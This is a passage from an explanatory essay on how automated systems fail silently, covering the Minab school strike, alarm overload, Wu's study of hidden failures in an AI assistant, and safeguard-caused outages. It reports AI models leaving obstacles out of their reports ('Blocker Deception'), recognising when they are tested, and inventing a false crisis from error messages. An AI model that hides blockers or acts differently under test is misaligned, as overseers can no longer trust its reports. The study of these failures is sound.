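The Ministry of Justice warns that trials could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device works correctly, and computer evidence is now part of many prosecutions. According to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the ministry wants any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, not evidence that a device merely captures or records. Judging by the Horizon case, this line will probably be hard to draw. Horizon calculated shortfalls, which sounds like generating evidence, but the bug at Dalmellington was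 in how it recorded a delivery.

Critics want faster action. Computer Weekly reports that Stephen Mason, an editor of a legal textbook on electronic evidence, has campaigned for the government to scrap the presumption. An article in the Solicitors Journal argues that the Law Commission's reasoning was wrong from the start. It also cites a bug in the courts' own computer systems, revealed in August 2025, that lost or overwrote evidence or made it appear lost.

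### The school in Minab

Subpostmasters and welfare claimants could at least dispute a record before a court or tribunal. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were responsible.

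The causes are still in dispute, partly because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon still had not released them. Most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

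These accounts largely agree that the US military's data were out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show the school and the base in one compound in 2013, and a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school in 2016. By the time of the strike, the school also had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt, according to The New York Times (2026). The military's target database still listed the building as part of the base.

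According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The military reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. In a letter, the Office of Senator Kaine complained that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

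Stale data may be only part of the explanation. According to Common Dreams, CNN's sources said senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date, and had bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency". If this is right, the officers knew the list was unreliable, though they may not have known about this particular entry.

The role of AI is more contested. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps select targets. It reportedly included Anthropic's Claude. In March, according to Gizmodo, officials told *The New York Times* that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike. Former military officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people. By September, press accounts of the Pentagon's investigation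 gave AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the causes, alongside outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed timelines. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives a similar list. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

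These positions are fairly easy to reconcile. The wrong entry was years old, so no AI model had to invent it, and Maven could have passed it on while working as intended. It is not yet known whether the speed of the campaign and people's trust in the platform removed the last chances to catch the error. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, since many people can review targets at once and can start before a war. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it.

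The laws of war put the burden of proof on the attacker. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers who doubt whether a school is being used for military purposes must presume that it is not. The United States has not ratified this protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon has instructed commanders in its manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Such a presumption works only if somebody has a doubt, and the database entry classified the building as military, so anyone who trusted it had no reason to think the building was a school. The school had its own website, but the people inside had no way to know about the entry or correct it.

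### Would human officials have done better?

People also simplify, rely on old files and refuse to admit mistakes. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified people in 2021. People also made the decision to trust Horizon, and officials in Australia had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before Robodebt.

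Automation can spread such a mistake much further, though. Before Robodebt, the department started about 20,000 reviews of this kind a year. At the scheme's peak, it sent about 20,000 letters a week. At the old rate, reaching 400,000 people would have taken about 20 years, giving courts and journalists many more chances to notice the mistake.

Different officials also tend to make different mistakes. If one official in ten averages incomes and the rest ask for payslips, most claimants with irregular work get the right result, and the different results in similar cases are a clue that something is wrong. A program that averages incomes does so for everyone with similar records, so there are no differing results to reveal the mistake.

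Uniform errors are easier to correct once they are found. Because Robodebt used the same method on everyone, claimants could sue as a group, and one legal argument applied to them all. If officials had instead made thousands of separate misjudgements, each might have needed its own hearing. Horizon was a harder case because its bugs were intermittent. Every branch ran the same software, but a subpostmaster whose accounts balanced had no reason to doubt it.

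Human decisions are not clearly easier to appeal. A claimant can ask an official for reasons and may change the official's mind, whereas a program with no field for an explanation can't take one into account. But the Post Office employed many people who could have listened to subpostmasters, and they defended the software instead. Officials help only if they have the authority and time to override the record and their employer wants them to.

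The objection is right that these injustices each began with people choosing to rely on a record they could have checked. That doesn't excuse the systems, because automation let an institution make that choice once and apply it to thousands of cases. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies less in whether a person or a machine decides than in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. Robodebt's managers could have checked at any time by picking a few hundred averaged debts and asking the employers for the payslips.

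## How warnings are missed or never appear

The analyst's note about the school in Minab never reached the commanders, and the wholesaler's warning about insulin was on line 214 of a list of 300. The stock program gave no warning at all about the four crushed boxes. So people can miss a failure because they have too many signals to read or because they have none. Adding alarms means fewer failures occur without a warning, but it also gives people more to read, which makes each warning easier to miss.

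### The cost of an alarm

In 1971 Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, pointed out that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The wholesaler could add another discontinued product to the list with almost no effort, but every pharmacy that received the list had to spend time on it. If an assistant takes ten seconds over each notice, the whole list takes 50 minutes. An assistant with ten minutes to spare will read only 60 notices and won't reach line 214.

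Nearly all of those notices were true but useless to the pharmacy. Many alarms in other systems are simply false, even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a monitoring system checks 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are real faults. It detects 99% of the faults and raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless events:

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 0.09

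The staff get about 110 alarms a day, and only 9% of them, a share called the alarm precision, point to a real fault. Precision is low because harmless events outnumber faults by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless events produces more alarms than the faults do. If the staff can read only 50 alarms a day and can't tell in advance which are real, they catch four or five faults, although the detector found nearly all ten.

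The same calculation for other detectors shows why a more sensitive one can leave people worse informed:

| Faults detected | Harmless events that raise an alarm | Alarms per day | Alarm precision | Faults found by staff who read up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% | 210 | 5% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 1% | 110 | 9% | 4.5 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 59 | 16% | 8.0 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 47% | 9.0 |

Staff find the most faults with the detector that misses one in ten, because they have time to read every alarm. But the faults it misses raise no alarm, so they may stay hidden much longer than faults whose alarms are waiting to be read.

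These figures are for staff who choose alarms at random. Staff will do better if the alarms include enough detail to sort them by urgency. They may do worse if, like the staff at Knight Capital, they generally don't read that kind of message.

### Why delays grow so quickly

Reviewers can fall behind even if they have enough time on average. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes for a typical alarm and can therefore handle ten an hour. In the simplest standard model of a queue, alarms arrive at random moments and some take longer to review than others. If s is the average review time and u is the fraction of the reviewer's time that the alarms require, the average time from an alarm's arrival to the end of its review is

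s / (1 − u).

With five alarms an hour, u is 0.5 and the average alarm takes 12 minutes. With eight an hour it takes 30 minutes, and with 9.5 an hour it takes two hours. Going from eight to 9.5 alarms an hour adds 19% to the work but quadruples the delay. Reviewers can't use idle time to clear alarms that haven't arrived yet, so a reviewer with little spare time needs a long time to recover from each burst.

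Once alarms arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog grows without limit. If staff get 110 alarms a day and read 50, the backlog grows by 60 a day. After five days they have 300 unread alarms, and clearing those would take six days even if no new ones arrived.

### Alarm floods and overrides

Bursts of alarms are common in industrial plants, because a serious fault disturbs everything connected to it. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind events.

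In July 1994, an electrical storm upset a Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, a cloud of escaped hydrocarbons exploded and injured 26 people. The UK's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms between them and spent only ten seconds on each, they would have needed 23 minutes.

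The base-rate calculation describes these accidents poorly, because many of the alarms were true. If a failed pump disturbs 40 instruments and each correctly raises an alarm, precision is 100%, but the operators still have to work out which alarm points to the pump. High precision therefore helps most when each alarm has a separate cause.

Doctors face something closer to the base-rate problem. When they order a medicine electronically, the software may warn them about an allergy, an unusual dose or an interaction with another drug, and they can usually override the warning. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings. In 2020 Tahmina Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46% to 96%.

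Doctors who override 90% of alerts may be ignoring good warnings or correctly rejecting bad ones, and a hospital has to examine individual cases to find out which. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Even correct overrides carry a risk, because a doctor who has rightly dismissed the last twenty alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be useless too.

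### More to review than people can read

AI has spread this problem to people who review written work, because authors can now produce drafts much faster. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring the work of software teams, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with high AI use merged 98% more code changes, and that each change took 91% longer to review. The comparison can't establish that AI caused either difference, but the queue formula suggests how the two could be connected. If reviewing takes up 45% of reviewers' available time and the number of changes doubles, it takes up 90%, and the average delay rises from 1.8 to 10 times the time spent on a review.

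Faros AI measured a much smaller rise than this. The teams may have had more slack or added reviewers, or the reviewers may have read less carefully. Managers can easily measure delay, but a hurried approval looks the same in the records as a careful one. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective article without new data, argues that human review can become a formality if reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it properly.

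On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, limited each submitter to two papers a month to reduce submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, its announcement, describes the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

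One month is too short to judge the cap, since submissions might have risen further without it. But a per-person cap doesn't limit how many people submit. It also delays a productive author's third paper regardless of its quality, so it reduces the moderators' work without necessarily improving the share of papers worth their time.

### When the monitor shows that all is well

At Three Mile Island, the operators had over a hundred alarms but did not know that a relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal holding the valve open had stopped, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed. At Milford Haven, the operators also had too many alarms, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut.

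Computer services can fail in the same way. A monitor might send a server a short message every few seconds and mark the server as healthy if it replies. A server whose disk has almost stopped working can still reply, because replying doesn't use the disk. Customers' requests do use it, so their pages never load. In 2017 Huang and colleagues named this "gray failure". *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) explains that its defining property is that a problem affects the application but the observer meant to notice it does not.

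Gray failures can last a long time because automatic repairs usually start only when a monitor detects trouble, and people look elsewhere first if the monitor shows a part as healthy. Wu cites research by Gunawi and colleagues, who collected 101 reports of hardware that slowed down without stopping. Some of these faults took hundreds of hours to diagnose.

Monitoring could have failed in the same way at the pharmacy. If head office had checked only that the stock program was running and sending every order its rules required, it would have seen no problem on the day the insulin ran out. To detect the shortage, it would have needed information from outside the program, such as a count of the boxes or a complaint from the customer.

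### Tests that repeat the programmer's mistake

Tests miss a fault when they rely on the same wrong assumption as the code. One way to get independent evidence is to have separate teams write the same program and compare the outputs. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both should fail on only one input in a million.

In 1986 the computer scientist John Knight and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson tested whether such mistakes are independent. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases.

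The programs were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, far more often than expected if their mistakes were independent, and in two tests eight programs failed at once. Some inputs were generally hard to handle. For example, several students who had never seen each other's work mishandled unusual arrangements of points in the geometry.

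Most of the tests that caused failures did so in only one program, so a second version would still have exposed many errors. The experiment undermines claims of extreme reliability based on multiplying failure rates. It also suggests that a programmer's own tests deserve less trust than a second version written by someone else, because one misunderstanding can affect both the programmer's code and tests.

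Wu describes a program that divided a report into messages by looking for headings. Its 12 tests all passed, but they used a heading format that the rest of the system never produced. In real use, the program sent three messages when it should have sent four.

### Twenty-two silent failures

This happened in a personal assistant that Wu, an independent researcher, has run continuously since March 2026. The system connects AI models to WhatsApp and Discord, runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries and reports. By June it had 4,286 tests of individual pieces of code and 827 governance checks on whether the system followed its own rules.

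Wu investigated 22 incidents that occurred between 9 April and 2 June. In each, something had failed while all the automatic indicators stayed green. Wu defines the underlying pattern as a failure whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on, and counted at least 28 instances of it, since some incidents contained several. They fell into five groups:

| How the failure stayed hidden | Incidents | Example |
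|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the development one | 1 | Malformed text stopped a monitoring program, which stayed off for seven days |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| The error message disappeared or lost its meaning | 5 | A used-up free quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
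| An error became convincing but false text | 4 | An AI model invented a crisis at another company |
| Someone omitted a step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | A new job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, an AI agent had noted in a file called HEARTBEAT.md that its task was complete. The agent treated this as an ordinary file, but if it contained any text, the system told the AI model to answer with a fixed code word when nothing needed attention. Another component removed that code word from outgoing messages. As a result, the system turned every reply to its owner into an empty message for 13 hours, although each component was working as designed.

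The 60-day failure involved backups to an external disk. Wu ruled out six explanations, including a disconnected disk and the wrong file permissions. The cause was the operating system's security rules, which were blocking the backup program. They were also blocking some of the tools Wu used to investigate, and those tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. An empty result could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the tool had been blocked.

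Wu found that how long a failure went unnoticed depended on where it was, and little on how complex the code was. Mistakes within a piece of code were usually found at the next test or run. The failures that went unnoticed longest were in the connections between components, or between the system and its surroundings, where no test ran. Wu studied only 22 incidents and ran no statistical test, so the pattern is plausible but still needs checking in other systems. It fits the case of Knight Capital's leftover Power Peg code, which lay dormant for nine years.

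### Who noticed, and what the checks could do

A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures. The clues were often as simple as a missing report or a summary that seemed shallow. Wu began setting aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as an ordinary user would, without programming, and continued to find more failures this way than the automatic checks did.

The tests of individual pieces of code found almost none of these failures, but Wu notes that this is largely because of how the incidents were selected. A failure that a test caught early never became a silent incident, so the figures don't show how many other failures the tests prevented.

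Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents. The governance checks in place before each incident would not have fully prevented any of them, though they could have given a partial early warning in two. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases (87%). Wu concludes that such checks are good at preventing repeat failures but poor at predicting new ones.

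The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with ordinary tests, a failure that a governance check prevented would have left no incident to review. The 87% is a judgement about future repeats, not a measure of how many actual repeats were stopped. The most informative result may be that in 12 of the 15 incidents, the checks had no category for what went wrong. Like the pharmacy's list of three statuses, they covered only possibilities somebody had already thought of.

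Sixty-seven of the checks had never worked. Programmers had stored their code under one name, but the program that ran them looked for it under another. The program found nothing, ran an empty instruction for each check and recorded a pass. This went on for months, until Wu deliberately introduced a fault that a new check should have caught and the check still passed.

The study covers one system on one computer over eight weeks, so its percentages can't be applied to AI agents in general. Wu ran the system and classified its failures, with help from Claude, which had also helped build the system and draft the paper. No independent raters checked the classification. Wu may also have been unusually attentive, which would raise the share of failures found by reading. Any failure still silent when the study ended is missing from the data, so some failures may stay silent for much longer than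 60 days.

### Errors that become plausible text

In four of the incidents, the owner received a false account instead of an error. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". A fail-plausible system's misleading signal gives the observer less reason to look further than a gray failure does, where the observer gets no signal.

The clearest case began with a single malformed character in some text that the system had collected for a nightly report:

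1. The character interrupted a program while it was writing a request to an AI model, so the request was incomplete.
2. The receiving program rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function sent that message to the channel meant for results, and the system stored it as if it were the model's answer.
4. A second AI model received these stored answers and was told to find connections among them.
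5. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent this to the owner as a routine report.

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had no such crisis. The system had given the AI model error messages and asked it to find a pattern, and trouble at a technology platform was a likely pattern to find in them. Wu added several protections, the most important of which was a change of two or three characters that sent log messages to a separate channel.

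In another incident, the system had saved an automatic alert in the owner's chat history. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the AI model treated the alert as part of the conversation and told the owner to change the computer's security settings. In a third incident, a model saw a list of relevant research papers and wrongly announced that a new version of the owner's project had been released.

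The remaining case shows that false reports don't require an AI model. When a weekly review failed, an ordinary backup program presented some leftover headings as the review and recorded that an AI model had written the text. The result passed casual inspection for weeks.

Wu tried to automate some of the human reading by using another AI model to critique each day's output. The model flagged real problems, including one fabrication, but it also flagged a text as cut short when it was complete. An AI reviewer can therefore add false alarms that a person has to check.

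Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people may overlook plausible failures for a long time because each satisfactory result encourages them to rely on a system more, whether or not they have checked that result. Serious failures may be too rare to correct their confidence. Kasneci and Kasneci call the resulting gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt", and say it may first become visible in a case with serious consequences.

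### Obstacles that AI models leave out

The AI model that described a crisis at Hugging Face had no clear sign that its material consisted of errors. In other cases, a model runs into a problem and leaves it out of its report. Suppose an agent has to summarise sales from three branches, but one branch's file is missing. It might add up the other two and describe the summary as complete. The total would look normal to anyone who didn't already know roughly what it should be.

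*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of two AI models, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Results on most other alignment tests were about the same. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models can often report obstacles if asked, but developers who use them outside Codex may have to write similar instructions themselves.

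OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests, has a section entitled "Blocker Deception" on models leaving obstacles out of their reports. The word "deception" suggests more than carelessness, although an omission alone doesn't show why the model left something out. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), doubts that similar scores on the other tests are reassuring. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognises a test, it could omit them more often in ordinary work than it did in the tests.

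The effect of an omission matters more to the report's reader than the reason for it. Reading the output was the most productive way to find failures in Wu's system, and it worked because the output still contained clues, such as a missing message or a strangely shallow summary. An agent that fills the gap and reports success removes those clues, so the reader would have to open the branch files and count them.

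## How safeguards cause new failures

To catch errors like the missing insulin, the pharmacy chain might have an assistant count the sellable boxes every evening. If a medicine's count differs from the program's records, the program stops reordering it until a pharmacist approves a correction. This safeguard would have exposed all twelve missing boxes. But if an assistant counts a shelf of insulin twice one Friday, and the only pharmacist who can approve the correction is away until Tuesday, the safeguard stops the program from reordering insulin and the branch runs out again.

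Reordering, which used to depend only on the program's records, now also depends on the count and on somebody being there to approve corrections. Head office could make the block expire after 24 hours, but then a real error left over a weekend would pass unchecked and lead to another safeguard. In a 2017 blog post, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein proposed that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either an attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour by a part meant to improve reliability. Knight Capital's technicians were attempting such a fix when they removed the new code from seven healthy servers.

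### Guards that rely on each other

Engineers often protect a system by duplicating its safeguards, but the duplicates can share a mistake, as the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment sometimes did. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on security at nuclear sites, Scott Sagan gives other reasons why extra guards may help less than expected. They add interactions, as Perrow warned, some of which can disable several safeguards at once. Guards may each do less when they know there are others, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

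Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of errors. If a second reviewer independently catches 90% of the rest, the total rises to 99%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 60%, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%, less than one careful reviewer alone. Two reviewers catch more than one careful reviewer only if each still catches more than about 68%.

A safeguard can also cause an accident directly. The designers of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added zirconium plates late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 one of the plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

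In an invented plant with ten hazards a year, each guard independently misses one hazard in ten and causes 0.05 accidents a year of its own:

| Guards | Accidents from missed hazards | Accidents the guards cause | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first two guards prevent nearly all the accidents, the third helps slightly, and the fourth does more harm than good. If the guards could also interfere with one another, the best number might be lower than three.

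### Amazon, October 2025

Interference of this kind started an outage of about 14 hours at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. According to Amazon's summary, the outage began in northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025 with DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services use.

Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. Amazon spreads DynamoDB's traffic over a large and changing set of machines, so it has automated the upkeep of these addresses. One program, the planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use. Another, the enactor, puts the plan into effect. For safety, Amazon ran three independent copies of the enactor in separate locations, and they interfered with each other as follows:

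1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The planner meanwhile wrote newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date.
4. The second enactor began its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.
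5. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped all the enactors from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

This kind of overtaking could not have happened with a single enactor working through one plan at a time. But Amazon had three so that if one broke down, the others could still update the addresses.

Clean-up programs seem to be a common hazard because their purpose is to delete things. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes one at Cloudflare that was supposed to remove unused blocks of internet addresses. In February 2026 it treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block, and withdrew about 1,100 before engineers stopped it.

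Another safeguard at Amazon made the outage worse the next morning. The load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, check each server's health and stop using any that fail. New servers were starting before their network connections were ready, so they failed these checks even though nothing was wrong with them. The load balancers kept removing and restoring working servers, which caused connection errors. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the errors ended.

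### The work that automation leaves to people

Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, pointed out that designers still leave the tasks they can't work out how to automate to people. People also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic system gets harder as the system improves. Operators lose skills they don't practice, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer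 can. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Amazon's engineers faced this sort of problem after they restored DynamoDB's addresses. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers has to renew a claim, or lease, on each one. Many leases had expired during the outage, and the system tried to renew so many at once that new ones expired before it could finish, which added to the backlog. Amazon says it had no established procedure for recovering from this. The engineers tried several measures before limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines. All the leases were restored about three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

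Evidence that people lose skills when they rely on automation is mixed. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014, the pilots could still mostly control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths during some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% after. Bainbridge would have predicted this drop, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or the doctors' workload.

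### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Security software needs broad access to a computer, because an attacker who has taken control could switch off an ordinary program. It also needs frequent updates, because new attacks spread quickly. Broad access and frequent updates improve protection but also make the software's mistakes more damaging.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The file specified which suspicious behaviour CrowdStrike's Falcon program should look for. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows can close an ordinary program that fails, but a failure in the kernel usually stops the whole computer.

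CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February, when CrowdStrike added a type of detection rule with 21 fields although the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because every rule of this type had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field, so Falcon never checked that field. One of the new rules in July required a particular value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, accessed memory past the end of the list, and crashed.

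CrowdStrike had several safeguards against bad files, and they relied on each other much as Sagan describes. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, but it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Testers had used wildcards in the 21st field. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike wrote that it had released the July rules partly because of "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and partly because earlier rules of this type had worked.

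Customers could delay new versions of Falcon, but not detection files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then many computers were crashing every time they started, often before they could download the correction. Staff had to delete the file from these computers one by one. Disk encryption, another safeguard, slowed this work because staff often needed a long recovery key to reach the file.

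### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of outages in the United States led many people to suspect a common cause. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, listed nine of them and collected what companies, officials and journalists had reported about each:

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A bug from July, exposed by extra load |
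| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A flood of data after a contractor installed a router |
| 13 November | Workday, which runs payroll software | Services at a backup site wrote to live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic | No details |
| 16 November | United Airlines | No details |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Patches for flaws in the programming language PHP |
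| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | No details |

On 18 November the *Washington Sun* cited three sources who said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused the week's outages (quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages*, 2026). Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) quotes a congressional official who said that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

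Organisations were patching far more than usual. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites figures from the security firm Qualys showing that Microsoft addressed over 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects.

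But a surge in patching doesn't show that patches caused these outages. Hochstein noted on 18 November that only the NSA's outage had been explicitly reported to involve patching work. The evidence for that case is good. The NSA had recommended critical patches for PHP in October, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in an interview that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). The NSA attributed the trouble to "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account but suggests less of a rush. As of 18 November, it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*).

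The case that patching caused the banks' outages has grown stronger since Hochstein wrote. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that on 24 November Brian Moynihan publicly blamed the outages on real-time patching prompted by AI. JPMorgan's statement about a software bug doesn't contradict this, since a patch can introduce or expose a bug. But an executive's explanation is much weaker evidence than a technical report like Amazon's, and blaming AI may be less embarrassing than blaming a bank's own testing.

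Later explanations of the failure at the FAA, which runs US air traffic control, do not involve a security patch. The FAA's contractor L3Harris was replacing old copper lines with fibre. By the FAA's account, roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilised ageing equipment, and the agency halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. On 30 November L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router and said that moving one circuit to fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied a device that L3Harris had installed, said the device had worked "exactly as it was configured" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and that monitoring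 of the network was inadequate (ABC News, 2026, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*). His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. The parties still disagree about whether one part was at fault or only the combination of parts.

The bug behind Microsoft's outage dated from July, so hurried patching in November doesn't explain that outage either. Workday's outage was reportedly caused by a link between its backup site and live databases. The broad claim made to Congress is therefore well supported for the NSA, plausible for the banks and probably wrong for Microsoft, the FAA and Workday. The other four cases are open, although Apple's "internal update" could have been a patch. Clayton attributed the disruptions to patching on a "much larger scale", according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*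 (Deutscher, 2026), but told a House committee the next day that there was no indication they were related. Both statements could be true if many organisations were under the same pressure to patch and each broke something different.

Safeguards contributed to failures in the cluster even where patching did not. Workday kept its backup site in case the main one failed, and Microsoft's spare gateway helped spread the failure.

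### Failures that nobody counts

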